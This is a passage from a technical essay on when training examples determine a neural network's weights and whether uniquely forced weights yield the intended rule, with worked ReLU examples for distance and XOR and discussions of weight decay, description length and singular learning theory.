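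Daniely and Granot also reconstruct many networks with two hidden layers, with a number of queries polynomial in the widths and the number of inputs. They assume that the first hidden layer is no wider than the input and that the rest of the network always responds to a change in any first-layer neuron. For most weights, the second condition holds if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. This is closer to a global result for deep networks, but it covers only those that meet these conditions.

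For smooth activations, queries can reveal curvature as well as slope. *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (Fornasier, Klock and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with one hidden layer whose outgoing weights are all 1. At any input point, the matrix of the output's second derivatives is a sum of one term per neuron, each dependent on that neuron's weight direction. The algorithm recovers the directions from many such matrices, then finds the signs and biases. With D inputs and m randomly oriented neurons, it needs on the order of Dm² log² m queries, roughly m log² m times the number of parameters. The theorem allows more neurons than inputs, as long as m log² m is at most of order D².

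*Beyond Overparameterization* (October 2026) also recovers the weights of deep networks from chosen queries, but its networks use an even power, such as z⁴, as the activation. For a fixed depth and power, the number of queries is polynomial in the number of inputs and the widths. Its ReLU version is a network that approximates the recovered function, so it does not identify the weights of an unknown ReLU network.

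### Recording the hidden neurons

If we can record every neuron's output as well as the final output, we can solve for the weights one layer at a time. Since tanh takes each value only once, we can invert a tanh neuron's output to find the weighted sum that produced it. We also know the previous layer's outputs, so each input gives one linear equation for the neuron's weights and bias. The same inputs supply equations for all the neurons, so the number of inputs needed depends on the width of the layers and not on the total number of parameters.

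Sarangi and colleagues prove that if the activation function is analytic, never takes the same value twice and is not a polynomial, one more input than the largest width is enough to determine the weights, for almost all inputs and weights. For a network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output, this means 101 inputs, compared with 60,803 under the 2q + 1 bound for final outputs alone. The recordings also fix the order and scale of the neurons, so no trivial symmetries remain. The exceptions include networks with duplicate neurons, because the next layer's weights on the two copies affect the recordings only through their sum.

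The inversion works only partly for ReLU. A positive output gives a linear equation in the weights, but a zero output means only that the weighted sum was zero or negative. In the |x₁ − x₂| network, the recordings at (1, 0) and (2, 1) give u₁ = 1 and 2u₁ + u₂ = 1, so u = (1, −1). The other two examples give v in the same way, so we no longer need the case-by-case proof. We still need all four examples, because each neuron is active at only two of them.

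Sarangi and colleagues show that recording the hidden neurons removes a factor of L, the number of layers, from the number of examples sufficient to approximately identify a ReLU network from random inputs. This guarantee applies to the function the network computes, not to its weights.

### When the fit is not exact

Suppose a two-neuron network without biases comes within 0.01 of the label at each of the four |x₁ − x₂| examples. We can repeat the proof with this tolerance. Every case that led to f(2, 1) = 3 or more now gives at least 2.97, which is still far from 1. In the remaining case, with the outgoing weights rescaled to 1, the first neuron satisfies

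u₁ = 1 + e₁ and 2u₁ + u₂ = 1 + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors at (1, 0) and (2, 1). So u₂ = −1 + e₂ − 2e₁, and it differs from −1 by at most 0.03. The same holds for the second neuron. In this case a small training error does imply nearby weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

Badly placed examples make the bound much weaker, even if they pass the rank test. If we replace (2, 1) with (1, 0.01), whose label is 0.99, the first neuron's equations give u₂ = −1 + 100(e₂ − e₁). The rank is still 4, but errors of up to 0.01 now allow u₂ to be anywhere between −3 and 1. To avoid this, each row of the Jacobian must be far from any linear combination of the others.

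A larger tolerance can also allow distant solutions. In the one-neuron example with labels 0, 1 and 2 at x = −1, 1 and 2, the exact solution is flat on the left. Any neuron that is flat on the right misses at least one label by 1/6 or more. The straight line with values −1/6, 7/6 and 11/6 misses each label by exactly 1/6, and a neuron can follow it past x = 2 and become flat anywhere beyond, such as at x = 10 or x = 1,000,000. The possible weights are therefore unbounded at a tolerance of 1/6.

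Inverse stability means that networks with nearly equal functions have nearly equal weights, up to symmetries. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that it fails in general, even if we compare the functions at every input. For example, a narrow hat with slopes of 1,000 and −1,000 and a base two millionths wide has a height of 0.001, so it is almost equal to the zero function everywhere. But its slope changes by −2,000 at the top. In any three-neuron network that computes this hat, one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must therefore have a product of size 2,000, so at least one of those two weights has size 44 or more, whereas a network can compute the zero function with all its weights equal to zero.

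*How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019) therefore compares the functions' slopes as well as their values. By that measure, the hat is far from zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that the paper proves inverse stability in this sense for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, under some further conditions. Ordinary training error doesn't measure slopes directly, and a steep piece affects it only if examples fall on that piece.

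## When many weight settings fit the examples, which one does training find?

The network for |x₁ − x₂| had four effective parameters and four training examples. Most networks have many more effective parameters than a small training set has examples, so the weights that fit usually form a continuous family. Which of these weights training finds depends on the starting weights and on any preference we add to training, such as one for small weights.

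### The XOR family

The XOR rule takes two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its full table has four examples. A ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters, including biases, but only seven effective parameters. By the counting rule from the previous section, four examples that avoid the kinks leave at least three numbers free.

The biases are not the only source of this freedom. Without them, the network

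ReLU(x₁ − s x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − t x₁)

fits the table for every s and t of at least 1. At (1, 0) the first neuron outputs 1 and the second is off, and at (0, 1) they swap roles. At (1, 1) the neurons receive 1 − s and 1 − t, neither of which is positive, so both are off.

Up to trivial symmetries, these are the only fits without biases. The first steps of the proof for |x₁ − x₂| also apply here, with (1, 1) in place of (2, 1), and leave only two live neurons with positive outgoing weights. Both must be off at (1, 1), so neither can have two positive incoming weights. The labels at (1, 0) and (0, 1) then determine the one positive incoming weight of each neuron.

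The members of the family compute different functions, and only the one with s = t = 1 computes |x₁ − x₂|. At (2, 1), for example, the output is 1 if s = 1, 0.5 if s = 1.5, and 0 if s is 2 or more.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in small steps in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the first neuron starts with incoming weights (0.5, −2) and outgoing weight 1, and the second starts as its mirror image. The first neuron's weight of −2 matters only when x₂ is 1, and the neuron is off at both of those examples, so training never changes that weight. Training raises the neuron's other two weights to about 0.83 and 1.20, whose product is 1, and then stops. This gives s = 1.20 × 2 = 2.4. Starting with −4 instead of −2 would give s = 4.8.

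### Does training reach zero error at all?

XOR was a standard test problem long before ReLU became common, and the early studies used sigmoid neurons. In *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks*, Blum (1989) proved that a manifold (a smooth family) of weights fits XOR exactly. If the output neuron is also a sigmoid, an exact fit needs targets such as 0.1 and 0.9, because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1.

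Blum also claimed to have found a manifold of local minima with nonzero error. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the error, so gradient descent can get stuck there. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) describes the dispute that followed. Experiments by Hirose and colleagues seemed to support the claim that such minima exist. Every run failed when the starting weights were within 0.05 of zero, none failed when the range was ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed when it was ±5. But Ida Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Egbert Boers proved that Blum's points are saddle points, where some small changes to the weights do lower the error.

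Hamey (1998) proved the claim in the title of his paper, *XOR has no local minima*. The abstract of Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers's *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* seems to contradict him, since it describes regions of local minima where hidden neurons are saturated, with outputs stuck at an extreme value. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, reconcile the two results by explaining that the supposed minima lie at infinite weights. A strictly downhill path leads from every finite setting to the lowest error.

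We cannot predict from such a path which solution training will find, or how quickly. Bland tested many millions of weight settings and found that the good ones form 16 separate regions with flat floors. When he continued training from points within these regions, most moved only a short distance, with little sign of converging on a common endpoint. The 16 regions reduce to two if we ignore the order of the neurons and the sign reversals that sigmoid networks allow. Networks in these two regions compute XOR through different intermediate steps.

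Fukumizu and Amari also explain why training can stall. If we take the best network with one neuron fewer, duplicate one of its neurons and divide the outgoing weight between the copies, every division gives the same function. These settings form a line along which the error is constant and the gradient is zero. Fukumizu and Amari prove that, under certain conditions, part of this line consists of local minima and the rest of saddle points. Training on one example at a time can drift along the line for a long time before it reaches the saddle points, where the error can decrease.

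Adding a hidden neuron can create local minima where training can get stuck with nonzero error. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a region of such minima in a network with three hidden neurons. Coetzee and Stonick (1996), in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, had already computed many points with zero gradient for small networks and found far more saddle points than local minima. According to Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, the numbers of both grow rapidly with network size, and the number of saddle points grows faster.

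### A unique solution that training never reaches

ReLU networks do not have the guaranteed downhill path of the small sigmoid network. Suppose we train two neurons without biases on the four examples that force |x₁ − x₂|, and the second neuron starts with incoming weights (−1, −1). Its weighted input is −1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −3 at (2, 1) and (1, 2), so it is off at all four. Small changes to its incoming weights leave it off, so the gradient of those weights is zero. The gradient of its outgoing weight is also zero, because that weight multiplies an output of zero. The same happens with any examples whose inputs are all non-negative.

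The first neuron then has to fit all four labels alone. Its best fit is 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂, which outputs 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.2, although every label is 1. If the neuron starts with incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and outgoing weight 1, gradient descent converges to this fit, with a total squared error of 0.8. Training from this start cannot reach the only setting, up to trivial symmetries, that has zero error.

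This happens often. If each incoming weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, independently of the others, a neuron has a 1/4 chance of starting with two negative weights. The chance that at least one of the two neurons does so is 7/16, so at least 7/16 of random starts (about 44%) are certain to fail.

A penalty on large weights shrinks (−1, −1) toward zero without turning the neuron on. An example with a negative input can turn it on. At (−1, 0), for instance, the neuron outputs 1 and receives a gradient whenever the network's output there is wrong.

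More neurons also make training less likely to fail. With ten, the chance that fewer than two start alive is about 1 in 34,000. This may partly explain why bad local minima don't seem to hinder the training of deep networks, a question that *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) discusses. But with eight spare neurons, the four examples no longer determine the function.

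### Preferring small weights

Weight decay is one way to choose among many fits. It adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small number λ, to the error. As λ shrinks to zero, the solutions approach a minimum-norm fit, which is an exact fit with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

Weight decay removes the freedom to rescale a neuron. Rescaling changes the neuron's outgoing weight a and incoming weights w but not the product |a|‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For a fixed product, a² + ‖w‖² is smallest when the two terms are equal, and it then equals 2|a|‖w‖. Minimising the sum of squared weights is therefore the same as minimising the sum of |a|‖w‖ over all neurons, which *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) calls the path norm.

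In the XOR family, the path norm is √(1 + s²) + √(1 + t²), which is smallest at s = t = 1. Among the two-neuron fits without biases, weight decay therefore selects |x₁ − x₂|.

Adding neurons does not change this answer. Every network f that fits XOR satisfies

f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) − f(1, 1) = 2.

A neuron with incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b contributes to this sum its outgoing weight times

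[ReLU(b + w₁) − ReLU(b)] − [ReLU(b + w₁ + w₂) − ReLU(b + w₂)].

Each bracket is the change in the neuron's output when w₁ is added to its input, so it lies between 0 and w₁. The brackets therefore differ by at most |w₁| and, by symmetry, by at most |w₂|. The smaller of |w₁| and |w₂| is at most ‖w‖/√2, so the path norm must be at least 2√2, which is its value for |x₁ − x₂|. Without biases, a neuron reaches the bound only if its weights point in the direction (1, −1) or (−1, 1) and its outgoing weight is positive. So any minimum-norm network without biases computes |x₁ − x₂|, whatever its width.

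If we allow biases and don't penalise them, uniqueness fails. The network

1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

also fits XOR with path norm 2√2, but at (0.5, 0.5) it outputs 1 where |x₁ − x₂| is 0. With four neurons, every weighted average of the two functions ties with them. Penalising the hidden biases as well breaks the tie in favour of |x₁ − x₂|, which needs none.

### A test for uniqueness under weight decay

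*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) gives a general test for networks with one hidden layer and no separate biases. It calls a solution p-unique if the only other solutions come from reordering neurons or splitting a neuron into several that point in the same direction.

Like the recipe for uniqueness proofs, their method lists the possible on/off patterns of a neuron across the examples. If the network is wide enough, training with weight decay is equivalent to a convex problem with a separate block of weights for each pattern and sign. All optimal solutions produce the same outputs on the training examples. Each block's weights also have the same direction in every optimal solution where they are nonzero, so these solutions can differ only in the size of each block's weights.

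Each block that appears in at least one optimal solution has a list of outputs on the examples. The convex problem has a unique solution exactly when these lists are linearly independent. Mishkin and Pilanci do not cover unpenalised biases, but the tie for XOR arises in the same way. The four neurons and the output bias give five lists of four numbers each, which are always linearly dependent.

When the test fails, which weights training finds can affect how well the network does on new data. In slides on this work, Mishkin and Pilanci describe drawing 10,000 networks from a set of optimal ones. All had the same training accuracy and norm, but their accuracy on new data varied.

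The best solution also depends on the strength of the penalty, λ, and can jump as λ changes. Mishkin and Pilanci illustrate this with a single neuron ReLU(wx) and the examples (1, 2) and (−4, 1.5), minimising half the squared error plus λ|w|. A positive w can fit only the first example and a negative w only the second. Without a penalty, the best choice is w = 2, because missing the label 1.5 adds less error than missing the label 2. But fitting the second example takes a weight much closer to zero, and when λ passes 2/3 the best w jumps from 4/3 to −1/3.

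### Minimum-norm fits with one input

When the network has one input, a kink in its graph where the slope changes by k adds |k| to the path norm, so the penalty favours fits whose slope changes as little as possible in total. The 2021 paper *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* describes all the minimum-norm fits for networks that also have an unpenalised straight-line term, and shows that there can be many.

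The examples (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) have slopes of 0, 1 and 2 between neighbours, so any fit must change its slope by at least 2 in total. Joining the points with straight lines reaches this minimum with kinks of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 2. The function 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) fits the same points with one kink of size 2. The two fits have equal penalties, but at x = 1.5 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.

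As with XOR, penalising the biases singles out one fit. A kink at position x then adds √(1 + x²) times its size to the penalty, so the two small kinks add √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65, while the single large one adds 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61, the smallest penalty of any fit. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) credits Boursier and Flammarion with the general theorem that, with penalised biases and a free straight-line term, the minimum-norm fit exists, has finitely many neurons and is unique.

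A fit can be good without being unique. *Ridgeless Interpolation* proves that if the labels come from a function with limited slope, every minimum-norm fit predicts new points as well as possible, up to a constant factor. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) bounds the error of minimum-norm fits for networks with several inputs, but it assumes the examples fill the input region densely, so its bounds are of little use with four or five examples.

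*Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (2023) tested whether ordinary training finds a minimum-norm fit. Trained networks with one hidden layer followed the minimum-norm shape closely near the centre of the data and varied more outside it. Training deeper networks did not strongly favour any particular shape unless a small amount of weight decay was added, which did not worsen the fit.

### Preferring short descriptions

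A small weight can take more digits to write down than a larger one, as 0.3719462 does compared with 1. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) warns that a network can "smuggle" information through such digits. The minimum description length (MDL) principle instead minimises the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. Among networks that fit the examples exactly, it chooses the one with the shortest description. In the XOR family, any code that gives small whole numbers short descriptions would favour s = t = 1.

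The two preferences can favor different networks. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies a simple formal language with a known network that is correct on every string. That network was an optimum under minimum description length (MDL), but not under the usual training objective, even with penalties on the absolute or squared weights.

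Chatterjee and Sudijono (*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, 2026) prove a guarantee for the ReLU network with the shortest description among those that fit the data. They define a small programming language with loops, conditions, addition and comparison, and show how to turn each program into a ReLU network that gives the same output on every whole-number input from 1 to N. Because the network repeats the same parts many times, a short program gives a network with a short description. If a program generated the labels, the shortest description of a network that fits them is therefore no longer than the description of the network built from that program.

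The rest of the proof is a counting argument, like the earlier guarantee for random inputs, but over networks instead of patterns of disagreement. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ networks have descriptions of at most 100 bits. With about 7,500 random examples, the chance that any of these networks fits all the data but is wrong on more than 1% of inputs is below 1%. The theorem therefore covers every network that ties for the shortest description.

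Their main example is primality. A program can test whether a number is prime by multiplying all pairs of numbers from 2 up to that number and checking whether any product equals it. If we label random numbers between 1 and N as prime or not, the shortest network that fits n of them has an expected error rate of at most a constant times ln(N)/n. Only about one number in ln(N) is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" already has an error rate of about 1/ln(N). For the bound to guarantee a lower error rate than that, n must be much larger than ln(N)², which is about 190 for N = 1,000,000. The n required could be far higher, because the constant grows with the cube of the program's length and the square of its number of variables.

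The theorem assumes that someone has found the shortest network, and it gives no reason to think that training by gradient descent would find it. It also covers only new numbers from the same range, up to N.

### Preferring solutions with many neighbours

Singular learning theory concerns how a network's own structure might favor some weight settings, without an added penalty. It models training as Bayesian updating, which starts with a probability distribution over the weights and shifts probability toward those that fit the data. A region of weight settings gains probability if many of them nearly fit.

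Suppose two weights, w₁ and w₂, each lie between −1 and 1. If the error is w₁² + w₂², the settings with error below 0.0001 form a small disc of area 0.0003. If the error is w₁²w₂², it is zero along two lines that cross at the origin, and the settings with error below 0.0001 cover an area of 0.22, about 700 times as much. The learning coefficient describes how fast this area shrinks as we lower the error threshold. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the crossing lines, and acts as a measure of how many parameters effectively matter. The theory's main theorem is that, as data grows without limit, the probability concentrates where the coefficient is lowest.

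The blog post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* disputes that this explains why networks predict new data well. Its main objection is that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. The link depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions and on the initial distribution over weights, and the post argues that the theory leaves both out.

The post's example is a machine that computes polynomials from 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two others, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. According to the post, this machine favours complicated polynomials over simple ones. In his reply, the mathematician Daniel Murfet was unsure whether the zero function or x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient. Counting the parameter settings that compute nearly the same polynomial gives 5/2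 for both, because each of the five polynomial coefficients contributes 1/2 whether its target is 0 or 1. A finer count slightly favours the zero function, so the example does not support the post's claim.

Murfet nevertheless accepts that in some models the simpler function has the higher coefficient. He answers that the learning coefficient measures how complex a function is to represent in a particular model, which may differ from how complex it is in the abstract. On that reading, the theorem can be true without explaining why networks predict well. That explanation would also need separate evidence that the two kinds of complexity are correlated in real networks.

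The post also objects that the theorem assumes unlimited data and an analytic error function, which ReLU networks don't have. Its author thinks the second assumption is harmless on its own, since smooth functions can approximate ReLU, but not when combined with the first. In the example with crossing lines, the probability concentrates at the crossing only slowly. Settings near the crossing, with both weights below 0.1 in size, make up 18% of those with error below 0.0001 and 55% of those with error below 0.00000001. With limited data, much of the probability can therefore lie elsewhere along the lines.

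For the XOR family, counting the nearby settings that also fit favours different weights than weight decay does. Near s = t = 2, small changes to s and t leave all four outputs the same. At s = t = 1, where the network computes |x₁ − x₂|, lowering either number raises the output at (1, 1), so fewer nearby settings fit. The post's explanation is that random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing random weights until some fit. But a random draw from the XOR family would almost never have s and t exactly equal to 1, so without a further preference this explanation does not single out |x₁ − x₂| either.

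## If the weights are forced, has the network learned the intended rule?

If only one function fits the examples, every network trained to zero error computes that function. Whether that function is the intended rule depends mostly on whether the architecture can compute the rule.

Suppose the network can represent the intended rule, and the labels are the rule's own outputs. Then the rule fits the examples, and since only one function fits them, a network that fits them must compute the rule. This holds for every input, however different from the examples, and requires no assumption about where the inputs come from. The four examples that force |x₁ − x₂| contain only numbers from 0 to 2, yet a two-neuron network without biases that fits them must return 1,007 for the inputs 1,000 and −7.

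If the architecture can't compute the intended rule, a uniqueness proof guarantees that the network gets some input wrong. The architecture can compute the one function that fits the examples, so that function isn't the rule.

### Two examples, two intentions

Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and no output bias,

f(x) = a ReLU(wx + b),

and the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2). Both labels are positive, so a is positive and the neuron is on at both inputs. There f(x) = awx + ab, which gives aw + ab = 1 and 2aw + ab = 2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives aw = 1. Then ab = 0, and b = 0 because a is not zero. The network computes ReLU(x), and its weights are unique up to rescaling.

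The forced weights make the network replace negative numbers with zero, which may be what its designer intended. But a designer who meant "return the input" could have chosen the same two examples, and would get 0 at x = −1 instead of −1. The proof that the weights are forced is the same in both cases, because it uses only the architecture and the examples.

This architecture can't return the input everywhere, because its output never takes both signs. A third example, (−1, −1), would reveal this, since no weights fit all three. But training can also fail to reach zero error because of a bad starting point, as with the neurons that start dead, so showing that no exact fit exists requires a case-by-case proof.

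More neurons would solve this designer's problem. With one input and no biases, a network with one hidden layer computes a straight line through the origin on each side of zero, however many neurons it has. The examples (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fix both slopes at 1, so f(x) = x for every input. If the network has exactly two neurons, the examples also fix its weights, which are those of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) up to trivial symmetries.

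More data can't make up for an architecture that can't express the rule. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits ReLU networks of a fixed width to x² between −3 and 3. With more examples, the error falls by almost a factor of ten as the kinks become better placed, but the number of kinks hardly changes. Outside the range, the network continues in a straight line. For example, if its last piece joins the points of the curve at x = 2.5 and x = 3, its slope is 5.5 and the network outputs 47.5 at x = 10, where x² is 100.

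### What the missing biases contribute

The four examples for |x₁ − x₂|, which are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), all have the label 1. Many other rules give the same labels:

| Rule | Output at (3, 1) | Output at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The distance between the numbers | 2 | 0 |
| The square of their difference | 4 | 0 |
| 1 if the numbers differ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if their sum is odd, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
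| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |

The architecture, not the examples, separates these rules, because doubling all the inputs of a ReLU network without biases always doubles its output. Going from (1, 0) to (2, 0) doubles the distance, but it quadruples the squared difference, makes the odd sum even and leaves the other two rules at 1. A designer who wanted "always answer 1" and used this architecture would get a network that is provably unique but wrong for almost every pair of numbers.

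"Always answer 1" comes back as soon as we add an output bias. The network

c + (1 − c)|x₁ − x₂|

then fits all four examples for every value of c. With c = 0 it computes the distance, and with c = 1 it always answers 1. With c = 0.5 it outputs 2 at (4, 1), where the distance is 3. Since c can change by any small amount, the weights are not even locally identifiable.

If only the output has a bias, c, then adding a fifth example, (0, 0) with label 0, determines the weights again. Both hidden neurons output 0 at (0, 0), so the network outputs c. The label therefore forces c = 0, and the original proof applies. If the hidden neurons have biases too, no finite list of examples is enough, for the same reason as with |x|.

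By leaving out the biases, the designer therefore assumes that the rule's output doubles when its inputs double. This is reasonable for a distance, since it should not matter whether we measure in metres or half-metres. But the designer knows this from understanding distances, because four examples with the same label could not have shown it.

### One spare neuron

Now keep the architecture free of biases and add a third neuron:

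|x₁ − x₂| + c ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

The new neuron outputs zero whenever the two inputs have a positive sum. They do in all four examples, so the network fits the examples exactly for any c. At (−1, −2) the correct distance is 1, but the network outputs 1 + 3c, which is 16 when c = 5.

A neuron like this can easily remain after training, because gradient descent without weight decay never changes a neuron that is off at every training example. Two runs that both reach zero error can then give different outputs wherever the inputs have a negative sum, because the neuron started with different random weights. Weight decay would shrink the neuron's weights toward zero.

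An example with negative inputs, such as (−1, −2) with label 1, rules out this particular neuron. The spare neuron can cause trouble elsewhere, though. For a small positive s, consider

½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + s(x₁ + x₂)) + ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − s(x₁ + x₂)) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

This network splits one of the original neurons into two, whose kink lines lie slightly to either side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Its output equals |x₁ − x₂| except in the narrow wedges between those lines. With s = 1/3 it still fits all four examples, but it outputs 3 at (9, 9), where the distance is 0. For any finite list of inputs off the diagonal, the network fits them all if s is small enough.

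### Storing examples instead of features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), an early study of overfitting from the AI company Anthropic, also trained networks to return their input. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, which the paper calls features. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999, so a typical list has about ten nonzero entries. The network compresses the list x into two hidden numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

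With two hidden numbers, the network represents each training example as a point in the plane. When the training set was small, these points formed the corners of a regular polygon, while the feature directions formed no clear pattern. Each example had its own direction, which the network could use to reconstruct it. With thousands of examples, the points no longer formed a clear pattern, but five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest. Between these two training set sizes, adding data first increased the error on new lists and then reduced it.

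Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment independently and found the same sequence, although features took over at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He found that this threshold depended on how often features occur but not on the strength of weight decay. Features took over once each had appeared roughly ten times, though the pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions. Marius Hobbhahn found similar behaviour with fewer and less sparse features.

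If a network stores its training examples, those examples can't show that it has learned the wrong rule. The rule "every input is one of these 20 patterns" describes 20 examples as well as "every input combines some of 10,000 features" does, and it has far fewer parts. It is wrong only because the designer wanted the network to handle new combinations. No training set, however large, could have produced a network that returns every input, because the architecture has only two hidden numbers, which can't carry 10,000 independent ones.

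### Good fits that disagree elsewhere

Later experiments show the same ambiguity in networks trained in the usual way. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. The million training strings fit two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that no closing bracket comes before its partner. The rules disagree on strings such as ")(", but the training set contained none of these.

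All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Most networks fell into two groups, one close to the counting rule and one close to the nesting rule. A small third group judged these strings by their first bracket alone. Those networks can't have done the same on the familiar strings, because that shortcut misclassifies half of the invalid ones.

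Which rule a network learned again depended on its architecture. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the random seed and other settings. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in the others. So a general preference for simplicity doesn't predict the outcome unless we also know which rule is simpler for that architecture.

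Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, varied the form of the input instead. They trained a network on the sine curve between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. When the input was x itself, the error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs provide the information that the rule repeats, which cannot be determined from one period of a curve. A polynomial of degree nine stays within about 1% of the sine curve on the training range but is completely different outside it. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other data, continued with something close to a sine wave even when its data came from the polynomial.

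In the same paper, a suitable form of input was not always enough for accurate predictions outside the training range. For the rule y = x², taking logarithms of both x and y turns the curve into a straight line. After training on inputs from 1 to 2, a linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% on inputs from 2 to 10. A neural network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, because nothing restricted it to straight lines.

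Noise is a further difficulty because uniqueness proofs assume exact labels. Suppose two rules have a root-mean-square difference of ε within the training range, and each label has random noise of size σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that with n examples, no method can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n ε/(2σ)) of picking the correct rule, whichever rule is true. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, this limit is 60% with 100 examples and over 99% with 10,000.

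When the data are a random sample, the intended rule may not be the best fit. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* starts its searches from small recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time and predict a formal language perfectly. The correct predictions are probabilities, which a finite sample of strings never matches exactly, so a search that penalised squared weights moved away from the perfect network. For strings of matched brackets, it ended with a network that fit the training sample 4.2% better than the perfect one but the test strings 10.7% worse. When the search penalised description length instead, the fit to the test strings was within 0.1% of the best possible.

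### Does the designer have to know the rule already?

The four examples for |x₁ − x₂| work because someone who knew the rule chose them. The designer needs the rule to label the inputs, to see which inputs exclude other rules, and to check that the architecture can compute it. Someone who can do all that could also set the weights to (1, −1) and (−1, 1) by hand. The argument from uniqueness to the intended rule therefore looks circular, because it seems to apply only when the rule is already known and training is unnecessary.

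Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) address this objection in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, because machine teaching designs training data for targets the teacher already knows. They reply that the teacher often has no other way to pass the target on. A geologist who can classify rocks can't copy this ability into a student's head, but can choose which rocks to show. Someone who wants to corrupt a spam filter may only be able to send it emails. And a person may know exactly what to extract from a web page but be unable to write the rule as parameters.

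In such cases, choosing the examples well greatly reduces the number needed. To locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, a learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about ten if it can choose each input after seeing the previous answers. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two, as in the earlier guessing game.

The teacher also has to know how the learner works. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that fits y = θx and penalises large values of θ. With a penalty of 0.1 × θ², the learner given the correctly labelled example (1, 2) arrives at θ = 2/1.1, or about 1.82, instead of 2. The teacher has to raise the label to 2.2 to correct this. Likewise, a uniqueness proof for exact fits has little bearing on a network trained with strong weight decay, which need not fit its examples exactly.

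We can also use the examples to check whether a network follows a rule we already know. Suppose a supplier delivers a sealed device that we know contains a two-neuron ReLU network without biases. If it outputs 1 at each of the four inputs, we can certify that it computes the distance between any two numbers. This conclusion would hold even if nobody had suspected that it did.

So the designer doesn't always need to know the rule, but does need to know that it belongs to a family the architecture can express. This is easy to check for a distance. But people mostly use machine learning where nobody can write the rule down, as in recognising faces, and there the objection still mostly applies.

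### A guarantee for rules about bits

Rules about bits are a middle case, because the number of possible inputs is finite. If the training set contains the whole truth table, every exact fit is correct on every row, even if the weights are far from unique, as in the XOR family. But 20 bits give 1,048,576 rows, so a training set usually covers only some of them.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) proposes a method for this situation. The method first estimates each bit's influence by counting how often the labels differ between pairs of training rows that differ only in that bit. It keeps the most influential bits, up to a limit K, and takes a majority vote among the labels of rows that agree on those bits. Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic, turns the resulting small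 table into a formula of ANDs and ORs. The method then repeats these steps on the remaining errors and combines the formulas with XOR.

The last step translates the finished formula into a ReLU network, gate by gate. For two bits, x₁ AND x₂ becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), and XOR becomes

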